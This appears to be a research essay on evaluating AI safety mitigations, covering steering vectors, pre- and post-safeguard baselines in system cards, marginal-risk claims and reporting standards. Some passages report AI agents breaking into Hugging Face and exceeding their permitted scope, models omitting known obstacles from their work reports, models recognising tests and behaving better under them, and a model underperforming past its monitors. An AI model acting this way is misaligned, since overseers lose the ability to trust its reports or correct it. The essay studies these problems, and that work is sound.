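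Researchers can't use a control direction to check whether they have misunderstood what their vector does. To check this, Luo and colleagues asked about each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. Steering improved the score with mistaken users in all four tests, which is the result a paper would naturally report. In three of them, it also lowered the score with users who were right, as would a vector that simply made the model contradict people. Human ratings of free-text answers were more favourable for one of the two models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With steering, it stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 points more often and did no worse with users who were right.

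### The comparators in four papers

The table below covers the 2025 and 2026 papers with results reported above that compare steered models with unsteered ones and measure at least one safety-related behaviour, such as sycophancy or jailbreak success. It leaves out papers whose full set-up is unclear. The papers included illustrate different designs, but there are too few to show what is typical.

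| Paper | Instruction | Control direction | Model | Sampling | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | None | None | Llama 2 7B chat, layer 13 | Answer scores, no sampling | Share of reversals |
| Luo and colleagues | None in the main experiment | 960, with equal disturbance | Qwen3-14B, layer 28 | Answer scores, no sampling | Tests against 320 directions of each kind |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, on harmful traits | Yes | None in the main results | Three named models | Temperature 1, top-p 1, ten responses per question | No intervals in the results tables |
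| *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | Two kinds | One, from randomly divided examples | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, layer 20 | Temperature 1 | 95% intervals across concepts |

The missing intervals matter for Heyman and Vandeputte's results on traits such as sycophancy. At equal coherence, their method beat the instruction by 12.3 points on one model but by only 1.0 and 0.7 points on the other two, and chance could explain those two smaller margins.

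*Guiding Giants* (2025), which proposes steering as a safeguard, reports its temperature (0.7) and top-p (0.9) and lists the phrases that produced its refusal vector, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". But its main test for refusals looks for the same phrases, with GPT-4o as a second check. A vector built to make those phrases more likely will tend to score well on such a test even if the rest of the answer is harmful. Scores from a judge that reads the whole answer would be better evidence.

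*AlphaSteer* (2025) states that adding a fixed refusal vector to every prompt can cause over-refusal, and its method is designed to leave activations on harmless prompts almost unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that its method preserved general knowledge on three of four models. It also reports that removing either of the method's two main components worsened the balance between safety and usefulness.

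A fine-tuned model can be another useful comparator. *CounterSteer* (2026), which uses steering to defend against prompt injection, found a kind of attack that its defence didn't stop. The researchers tested other defences with the same search for working attacks, trying 24 wordings per case. Two published defences that also work while the model runs failed on 17 and 18 of the 18 cases, while a fine-tuned model failed on one. The fine-tuned model had been trained on similar wordings, so it may do worse on new ones.

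### Steering as a research probe

Many researchers who use steering don't propose it as a safeguard, and could reasonably object to this list of comparators. *What Drives Representation Steering?* steers refusal up and down to study how it works inside the model. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses concept vectors to audit a model. In *AuditBench* (2026), investigators use steering to draw out models' hidden behaviours.

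The objection is right about instructions. The claim that a direction affects refusal doesn't imply that steering is the best way to produce refusals, so an instruction that works better doesn't refute it. Side effects also matter less, since nobody will use the steered model. The unsteered baseline is still necessary, and the control direction becomes more important because the claim is about what the direction means.

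An auditing tool needs different evidence. If steering leads a model to disclose a hidden behaviour and investigators then confirm it by other means, the discovery is valid even if a random vector would have had the same effect. But investigators need to know how often steering produces false confessions, which they can measure by applying the same procedure to models without the hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* tunes the steering strength for confessions on a separate set of examples, which reduces the risk of an overstated success rate but doesn't measure false confessions.

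For a safeguard, the most important comparisons are with the unsteered baseline and the instruction, along with tests on harmless requests. A control direction is also worth running, even if the developer doesn't care why the vector works. If a random direction does equally well, the developer should check whether the model has become safer or has merely stopped making sense.

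## What AI companies publish about models with and without safeguards

For most popular chatbots, only the company that made the model can supply the pre-mitigation baseline, whereas anyone can switch off a steering vector in an open model. Companies that publish this baseline usually put it in the system card released with the model.

### Six companies' disclosures about their 2024 models

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what six companies had published about dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons. They described each company's documents in prose instead of scoring them. Their findings come to this:

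| Company and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether "low-refusal" versions crossed set thresholds | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Results, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | None | Brief refusal test |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

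Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without mitigations, that their methods differed, and that many results were too vague to use. Meta published only one sentence about its chemical and biological tests, reporting no "meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Meta did not say whether the tested model had safeguards.

Companies also used imprecise terms for the model without safeguards. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the model still refused requests. Anthropic did not state how often its "low-refusal" versions refused. Such refusals lower the baseline and make safeguards look less effective than they are. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses a third of them at random. Its measured baseline is 40%. If the released model answers 10%, the safeguards appear to lower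 the score by 30 percentage points when they actually lower it by 50.

### Why one result is not enough

If a company tests only the safeguarded model, readers can't tell how much harm would follow if someone bypassed the safeguards by jailbreaking the model, retraining it or stealing its weights. At the time of the review, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. But Google's published tests of dangerous abilities covered only the safeguarded model.

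If a company tests only the model without safeguards, readers don't learn whether the safeguards work. This may not matter for a model that can't provide dangerous information, but the company may use the same safeguards on a more capable successor, and nobody will know if they are weak.

Some people object that a company needs only one good result to justify a release, showing either that the model cannot cause serious harm or that its safeguards reliably prevent it. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help companies and governments plan for later models and for failures. The objection is reasonable for a level claim, such as "this model is safe to release", but not for an effect claim about the safeguards.

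Bowen and colleagues illustrated their proposal with four commercial models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP that the released models almost never refused. They treated the scores as a lower limit on what each model knew. They checked this approach on open Llama 3 models, where fine-tuning removed most refusals but left the multiple-choice scores about the same.

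To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. A language-model judge then scored the answers:

| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a later summary of this work, sets illustrative limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeds both limits. o1 scores as high on knowledge but stays within the compliance limit because it usually refuses, so a company could release it through its own service but would have to guard the weights closely. With a knowledge limit of 80%, all four models would be acceptable, and GPT-4o's compliance would be a warning about its successors.

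The compliance rates are imprecise because there were only 39 requests. If each request counts as a yes or a no, 5 successes out of 39 give a 95% interval of about 6% to 27%, so the true rate for any of the three better models might exceed the 20% limit. GPT-4o's rate is clearly above the limit.

These two columns also don't compare the model before and after safety training, because both come from the released model, with one measuring its knowledge and the other its willingness to help. GPT-4o's 50% might be down from 95% or from 55%. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same 39 requests to a version without safety training. Even if companies followed the paper's advice and published both a knowledge test and a refusal test, readers would still not know how much difference the mitigation had made.

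### One Claude model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic now sells some of its models in two configurations, which would make the effect of safeguards unusually easy to measure. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. If Anthropic gave both the same dangerous requests, any difference beyond chance would be due to the safeguards.

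Anthropic says it runs each test on either Mythos, to measure what the model can do, or Fable, to measure what ordinary users get, and labels the results accordingly. Its chemical and biological scores come from Mythos or from a version with even fewer safeguards. These scores indicate the danger if Fable's filters fail, but not how much the filters reduce that danger.

Anthropic tested harmful requests with and without a simpler safeguard, the safety instructions in the Claude.ai website's system prompt. It found that the instructions improved the model's responses in both single exchanges and longer conversations, but the card's summary doesn't give the size of the improvement.

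Mythos is a baseline only for Fable's additional safeguards. It has had safety training and refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, although Anthropic describes it in one passage as having no safeguards. The baseline for that training is a helpful-only version of Mythos, which Anthropic also built. Expert testers generally used the helpful-only version because refusals would have lowered the scores.

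This baseline has two weaknesses. The helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training than the final model, so any later training could explain a difference between them. It also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not affect its conclusions, but "a small fraction" is hardly more precise than the 2024 description "low-refusal".

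It can also be hard to tell which version produced a score. Anthropic first says that it ran all its catastrophic risk tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it says that several of the biology scores come from the earlier helpful-only version. It attributes scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks to Mythos 5.1. Both exceed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 for notable ability, but the first does so by only 0.01, so a small difference between versions could change that result.

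Another virology test shows why a company can't always take a baseline from its own older documents. Anthropic updated the test's software and scored two earlier models with both versions. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 with the update, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and an author comparing models across two system cards should be just as cautious about gaps of this size.

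For the previous pair of models, Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because it used the same underlying model. That seems a fair inference about the weights, but people who use Fable 5 get the whole system, including safeguards that can pass a request to a different model.

### OpenAI's comparisons with earlier models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in OpenAI's products. These tests isolate the model's own behaviour, as a test of safety training should, but their baseline is the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than Astra before its safety training.

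The choice of prompts made Sol's scores lower. OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreaks designed to defeat earlier GPT models, then tested both old and new models on a fixed set of them. Suppose two models each resist 90% of attacks but have unrelated weaknesses. If researchers keep only the attacks that defeat the older model, it will resist none of them, while the newer one will still resist about 90%. The newer model will look far safer, even though the two are equally safe.

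OpenAI acknowledges that it expected low scores from the older models for this reason. It also took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data, which tests whether Astra learned more than the attacks it trained on. The comparison with older models is still unfair if that attacker had targeted them. OpenAI's other jailbreak test makes a fairer comparison, because the attackers adapt to each model's answers over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models there too. For that test, OpenAI also reports how often a model withstands all n attempts, which makes the number of attempts explicit.

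OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released, so a reader may not know exactly which version supplied the baseline. It adds that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with newer ones, because the tests, the judges and its own policies have changed.

OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, then ran the same prompts with one safeguard, which combines warning signs across conversations. This is the right design for measuring the safeguard's effect. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also clearly identifies its baseline as the version of 15 August 2025. OpenAI says that an update on 3 October reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Because this is a relative figure, readers also need the underlying rates.

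Other figures give a rate with or without safeguards, but not both. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with its harassment policy without the safeguards outside the model. That leaves about 466 violations per million responses. The estimate is for conversations like those people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking, and it doesn't show how many of the 466 violations the outer safeguards would catch.

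In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the outer safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The incident shows the result without those safeguards. To judge the result with them, readers would need to know how many times OpenAI replayed the attack and how often the safeguards stopped it.

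In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. "Substantially" could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%, and the difference matters to someone who relies on the reports. Testing the claim would require running the GPT-6.2 models on the same tasks with and without the instructions, because a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of changing the model.

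OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and adjusted them to refuse more high-risk requests. Here too, the new models' scores from just before the adjustment are a better baseline for measuring its effect than the previous model's scores.

### When a model recognises the test

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether models would exceed their permitted scope when a task was difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large unless the test was very small. But Astra might have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

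The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. If a model recognises a share a of the test cases, and misbehaves at one rate when it recognises a test and another when it doesn't, then:

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 6%. If new training makes it recognise 90% of them but changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 2.8%, while the rate in real use is still 10%. A baseline and a large sample would not reveal that behaviour in real use is unchanged.

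Test awareness doesn't distort the comparison if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. It also matters less when the mitigation is an external filter, because researchers run the same model on the same prompts with and without the filter, and the model should recognise about the same share of tests each time. Comparisons between a model and its predecessor are the most vulnerable, because the two may differ both in how often they recognise a test and in how they respond when they do.

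In tests of dangerous abilities, the baseline can also be too low. If a helpful-only model deliberately did badly, both the danger and the benefit of the safeguards would look smaller than they are. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on tests without its monitors detecting it, though this does not show that it tends to do so. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no deliberate underperformance.

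Researchers can look for test awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Counting these remarks misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If such remarks became rarer from one model to the next, readers would not know whether the later model suspected tests less often or just mentioned its suspicions less.

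According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, although the two scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment is losing ground. That could be right, but the scores alone don't establish it, because how much the tests mislead depends on how differently the model behaves when it suspects a test. Companies comparing two models could report each model's misbehaviour separately for cases with and without signs of this awareness.

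Tests based on real work may also be harder for models to detect as tests. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a much smaller improvement than the fall from 48% to zero, though the two tests measure different behaviour.

### The different baseline in claims of marginal risk

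When a company writes that its model gives little "uplift" to criminals, it is usually comparing what people could do with the model to what they could already do with the internet, textbooks or existing AI models. The difference is the model's marginal risk. The baseline is usually not the same model without safeguards.

Suppose that researchers ask groups of novices to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure and count how many of the steps they get right:

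| What the novices can use | Steps right |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% |
| Internet and existing AI models | 35% |
| New model without safeguards | 50% |
| New model with safeguards | 38% |

The safeguards lower the result by 12 points. The marginal risk of the safeguarded model is 18 points compared with the internet and 3 points compared with existing models. A company that publishes only the 3-point figure can honestly call the added risk small, but that figure doesn't show that its safeguards work well, because a weak model with no safeguards could produce the same figure.

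A baseline of existing models also rises with every release. If five models in a row each add 3 points, the total increase is 15 points, even though each model adds little to what was available before it.

Anthropic's expert testers rated uplift on a five-point scale of this kind, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biology experts gave the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0, so the score depends a lot on the rater.

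In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without it. No team attempted the task without the model, so the exercise provides only participants' opinions in place of a baseline.

### How complete the reports are

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) later graded a small set of these documents in detail, which Bowen and colleagues had not done. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately before all three agreed on a result. They also invited each company to respond.

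At least one company fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single test came close to that. These are the best results for each report:

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met, best test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports that Reed and colleagues picked included a sample question, a full account of how the model was prompted, or a description of concrete results that would prove its conclusions wrong. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so typical reports were probably worse.

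The format of a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. When the test's developers required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A company that relied on the easier format could conclude that a new model was no more dangerous than the last.

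The STREAM results measure how well companies describe their tests, not how well their safeguards work. One criterion covers which safeguards were active during a test, and a company can meet it by naming them, without repeating the test with the safeguards off.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader still. Its researchers score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about training data, computing power, how people use their models and other topics. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had revised the questions and added companies in between. Adding four companies that average 20 to ten that average 58, for example, would lower the average to 47 even if none of the ten disclosed less. The fall is therefore weak evidence about any one company, and it doesn't show whether companies publish pre-mitigation baselines more or less often.

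In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that outside testers mostly had access only to the released model. In their 2026 system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic both report testing models with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic gives outside testers a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. Companies have made more progress on testing models both with and without safeguards than on running the same test under both conditions.

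### Reasons for withholding results

Companies have the best case for secrecy when details, such as the wording of a working jailbreak, could help someone cause harm. Bowen and colleagues accept this and suggest that companies give the details to government institutes and tell the public at least whether a model crossed a set threshold. A success rate is much less sensitive than the prompts used to measure it. A high rate without safeguards could help thieves identify which model is worth stealing, but companies already reveal this when they announce that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, as OpenAI did for Astra in cybersecurity.

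Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, since they may end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues reply that readers would learn a lot from one example, redacted if necessary, with little risk. Commercial secrecy is a more plausible reason to withhold training methods or filter designs than two percentages and a model version.

Building a helpful-only model creates a risk because someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this. The risk matters most for companies that would have to build such a model only for the report. Anthropic already has one, so running another test on it adds little risk.

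Safeguards also change after release, which can make a published result out of date within days. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and two days later revised its description of the safeguards against using the model to develop other advanced language models. According to Anthropic's fuller change log, the new safeguard sends such requests to an Opus model. The same revision corrected several charts mislabelled Mythos instead of Fable. A reader who used the original charts would have attributed those results to the wrong configuration.

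Changes to a filter don't justify leaving out the baseline, which stays valid as long as the model's weights and the test stay the same. After such a change, the company only has to rerun the test with the filter on.

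## Reporting rules that would let a claim be refuted

Companies and researchers mostly decide for themselves what to report about a mitigation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra also worries that discussion of outside auditors is further along than the claims they would audit. Several researchers have drafted reporting standards that could produce verifiable claims. These mostly cover model versions well but are much weaker on the pre-mitigation baseline.

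### What the standards require

Gringras and Salahshoor wrote a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for the kind of applied research they had audited. They propose that journals reject a paper without review if it does not state the exact model version, the status of any reasoning mode, and whether its conclusions are about the most capable models or a cheaper tier. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences.

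*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities. Reed and colleagues used this standard to grade company reports. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes five questions for authors submitting to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

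| Standard | Baseline | Model version | Sampling | Uncertainty | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI | A comparator of any type | Exact ID and test dates | Settings and runs per item | No separate item | No separate item |
| STREAM | Human performance or another comparison | Exact version and active safeguards | Number of runs | Yes | Yes, and whether authors set it in advance |
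| Navaie's code | Baselines that match the claims | Versioned releases | Enough experimental detail | Yes | Plausible falsifiers |
| NeurIPS proposal | The base model, for claims of improvement over it | Exact version or checkpoint | Enough instructions to rerun a public test | Confidence intervals | Not among the five questions |

None of the four reporting standards explicitly requires a pre-mitigation baseline for every effect claim. In STREAM, "baseline" means how people perform on the same test. A company must state which safeguards were active, and it gets credit for reporting results under other test conditions, which could mean switching the safeguards off or just changing the prompt. This gap is understandable, because McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for claims about what a model can do, not how much a safeguard helps. VERSIO-AI has a similar gap, since its comparator could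 be a doctor or a rival model.

Navaie's code comes closest. It gives a paper full marks for evidence only if the paper's baselines match its claims, and the baseline that matches an effect claim is the same model without the mitigation. The code also sets stricter minimum duties for claims with higher stakes. For a claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure, these duties include an independent replication or adversarial test, a red-team report and an audit of uncertainties. The baseline principle is on the list for ordinary research claims but not on this one, so it applies to these higher-stakes claims only if authors treat the duties as cumulative.

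Vishwarupe and colleagues list the evidence that different kinds of claim need. They require access to the base model for a claim that training reduced toxic answers by 80% compared with that model, but not for a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. The first is an effect claim and the second is a level claim. However, a base model that follows instructions poorly would be a weak baseline for safety training.

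The guidelines for software engineering research by Baltes and colleagues recommend an open model as a baseline, which is yet another sense of the word. Company announcements often compare a model with the one before it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that by "safer than its predecessor", the company means that a model scored better on a set of tests someone built. This definition is clear, but it doesn't identify what caused the improvement.

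All of these standards would fix this omission if they required anyone who claims that a mitigation changed a rate to report results from the same test on the same model without the mitigation, or to explain why they could not run that test.

The standards also differ on where the information has to appear. Under STREAM, a detail counts only if it is in the report itself, so a company fails if readers have to find the human scores in the benchmark's original paper. Navaie accepts appendices and linked material. STREAM's rule is better for someone who has to judge many reports quickly, but Navaie's is enough for someone who wants to repeat a test.

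### Public, controlled and restricted evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues are mainly concerned with evidence that authors can't safely publish. They propose that authors list each safety claim in a paper, describe the system and conditions they tested, and place the evidence in one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
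| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Everything with a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary and reasons for redactions with the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

A restricted claim can stay in the paper, but the authors can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or that its mitigations are adequate. For example, a company might write that a new safeguard has caused no problems in 90 days of use. If nobody outside the company can check the records, readers could treat this as operational experience but not as a reason to approve a release.

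Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, because authors might otherwise claim secrecy to avoid scrutiny. The confidential panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim. In a fictional example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, the panel accepts a claim based on 2,400 secret prompts, but notes that the judge disagreed with human reviewers on about 8% of a sample and that the authors had not included this error in their calculations. The statement would tell readers about this weakness without revealing the prompts.

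The proposal covers only models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations (the threshold in EU law), some smaller models intended for broad release, and papers that test for certain dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that estimate, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the basis of the Vicuna version that Luo and Han tested, took about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Many papers on jailbreak defences would therefore probably be exempt. So would a paper that reported a fall from 80% to 4% without arguing that the mitigation was adequate. A baseline is easiest to run for these papers, so there is little reason to exempt them from that requirement.

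Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy, and that regulators treat reviewed findings differently from other claims. This is plausible for papers about new methods. But results for safeguards that outsiders can't switch off usually appear in system cards, which companies don't submit to conferences, so a conference rule would not supply the missing baselines for commercial models.

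Confidential reviewers might be too close to the companies, since few people have the expertise and many of them have worked with the main developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit panel members to three-year terms, exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, and log all access to the material. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but shrink an already small pool of reviewers. The planned pilot would cover at most five papers per cycle, at 40 to 60 hours of panel time each. At that rate, 100 papers would need 4,000 to 6,000 hours. Using a single reviewer for material that is confidential but not hazardous could reduce that total.

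Another objection is that a repeatable test may still be weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require authors to state whether they tested the model offline or in a live product, and which safeguards were running. This rule would stop authors from presenting an offline result as evidence about a live product, though it can't make the test realistic.

### A vague claim rewritten

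Batalis recommends asking two questions about any result: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Suppose a paper concludes that "our filter makes the model substantially safer without reducing its usefulness". The sentence doesn't answer either question, so no replication could contradict it. A refutable version might read like this, with invented names and figures:

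> Version 1.2 of the filter lowers the best-of-10 attack success rate of Model M by at least 10 percentage points and raises refusals of harmless requests by no more than 5 points. The test used the released weights of Model M, revision 4e1a, without quantization, and a random 400 of 800 harmful requests that had played no part in the filter's development. Each request was put into the same published role-play prompt. The model generated ten responses per request at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, with seeds 0 to 9 without the filter and 10 to 19 with it. An attack counted as a success if two people confirmed at least one response that Judge J, version 3, had flagged as harmful. Attacks succeeded on 120 requests (30%) without the filter and 48 (12%) with it, a reduction of 18 points (95% interval 13.8 to 22.2). On 500 harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 2% to 5%, an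 increase of 3 points (1.2 to 4.8). The claim is wrong if a repeat of the test on the other 400 harmful requests gives a 95% interval for the reduction entirely below 10 points, or if a repeat on new harmless requests of the same kind gives a 95% interval for added refusals entirely above 5 points.

The human confirmation matters because ten responses per request give Judge J ten chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. Confirming the flagged responses corrects these errors but doesn't find harmful responses that the judge missed, so people should also check a sample of unflagged responses from each condition.

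The interval depends on how many requests changed in each direction. Say that 80 of the 400 succeeded only without the filter and 8 succeeded only with it. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of requests, the standard error of the reduction is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 18 plus or minus 1.96 times that. The paper should give b and c so that readers can check the interval.

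The authors chose the 10-point threshold. If they had claimed a reduction of exactly 18 points, a tiny shortfall would have refuted the claim, while a useless filter that blocked one attack in a thousand could have met a claim of merely some effect. A good threshold is the smallest reduction that would justify using the filter, given the harmless requests it blocks.

Another team now repeats the test on the 400 requests that the authors set aside. These are four possible results:

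| Success without filter | Success with filter | Reduction (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% | 17 points (12.8 to 21.2) | Supports the claim |
| 28% | 19% | 9 points (5.2 to 12.8) | Doesn't settle it |
| 30% | 26% | 4 points (0.5 to 7.5) | Refutes the claim, though the filter may help a little |
| 5% | 1% | 4 points (2.0 to 6.0) | Refutes the claim, but the baseline needs explaining |

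In the last row, the filter stops four-fifths of successful attacks, a larger share than in the original test. But chance can't explain why the same model would have a baseline of 30% in one random half of the requests and 5% in the other. One team probably used a different chat template or made some other mistake, and the teams should find it before drawing conclusions about the filter. If the original paper had not included its baseline, nobody would have noticed the discrepancy.

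Authors who name a refuting result should also state how large the repeat test must be, because a small test will often fail to refute a false claim. If the filter's true effect were 4 points, a test with 400 requests would refute the claim about nine times in ten. A test with 50 requests would do so only about one time in five, because its interval would usually be wide enough to include 10.

### When the model is no longer available

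Model M has public weights, so anyone can keep a copy. A company can withdraw a hosted snapshot at any time, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the test exactly. Authors can prepare for this by saving every response from both conditions, along with the full prompt, the model ID and the date. In the example above, the 8,000 responses to harmful requests would take up only 24 megabytes, at about 3 kilobytes each.

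Other researchers could rescore the saved responses with a better judge, check the arithmetic and calculate a new interval. If the mitigation is a filter that only decides whether to block each finished answer, they could also rerun it on the undefended model's saved responses and recalculate the success rate with the filter. This would not work if the attacker adapts, because a blocked answer would change the next prompt. It also would not work for refusal training or steering, which change the answers themselves.

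Authors who save data could also publish a hash of the files, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a character in them. Navaie includes lists of such codes among measures against cheating. A matching hash shows that the files haven't changed since it was published, but not that the data were genuine.

Running the same experiment on an open model gives later researchers a version they can repeat in full. Suppose the filter lowers the attack success rate by 18 points on a hosted model and by 15 on an open one. If another team confirms the 15-point drop a year later, the filter probably works, and the hosted-model result becomes more credible. That result is still unconfirmed, however, because an attack that works well on one model may hardly work on another, as Luo and Han found.

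If neither option is available, authors can limit the claim to specific dates: "Between 1 and 5 September 2026, the filter lowered the success rate on this hosted model by 18 points." Readers can't assume that this still holds for the product. The result that would refute the claim also has to change, for example to a reduction below 10 points when independent reviewers score the saved responses. Authors should choose that result before the model becomes unavailable.

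When safeguards are built into a commercial model, only the company can produce the baseline, so saved responses from its own tests would help most. The company could also keep retired versions of the model, with and without safety training, for approved auditors. This would preserve the whole comparison, but the company would have to store a model with few safeguards securely for years.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

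A precise claim can still mislead if the authors chose it after seeing the results. Suppose researchers test a useless defence with three judges and four attacks, which gives twelve comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of showing an effect by accident, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false result would be about 46%. In practice the comparisons would overlap, which would lower this figure, but an author who reported only the best one would still have an unfair advantage.

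Preregistration makes a claim easier to refute. Before the test, researchers publish a dated plan that names the main outcome, test set, attacks, number of tries and judge. For a mitigation, the plan should also state the smallest reduction that would count as success. McCaslin and colleagues give an example from tests of dangerous abilities, in which a company registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills.

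The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor shows what preregistration can and can't do. They registered their hypotheses before the analysis and reported finding no support for one of them, that negative conclusions were more common for older models. They also listed their departures from the plan, such as adding full texts to a study they had planned to limit to abstracts. Their figure that 18.4% of papers state when the model was tested comes from that added part.

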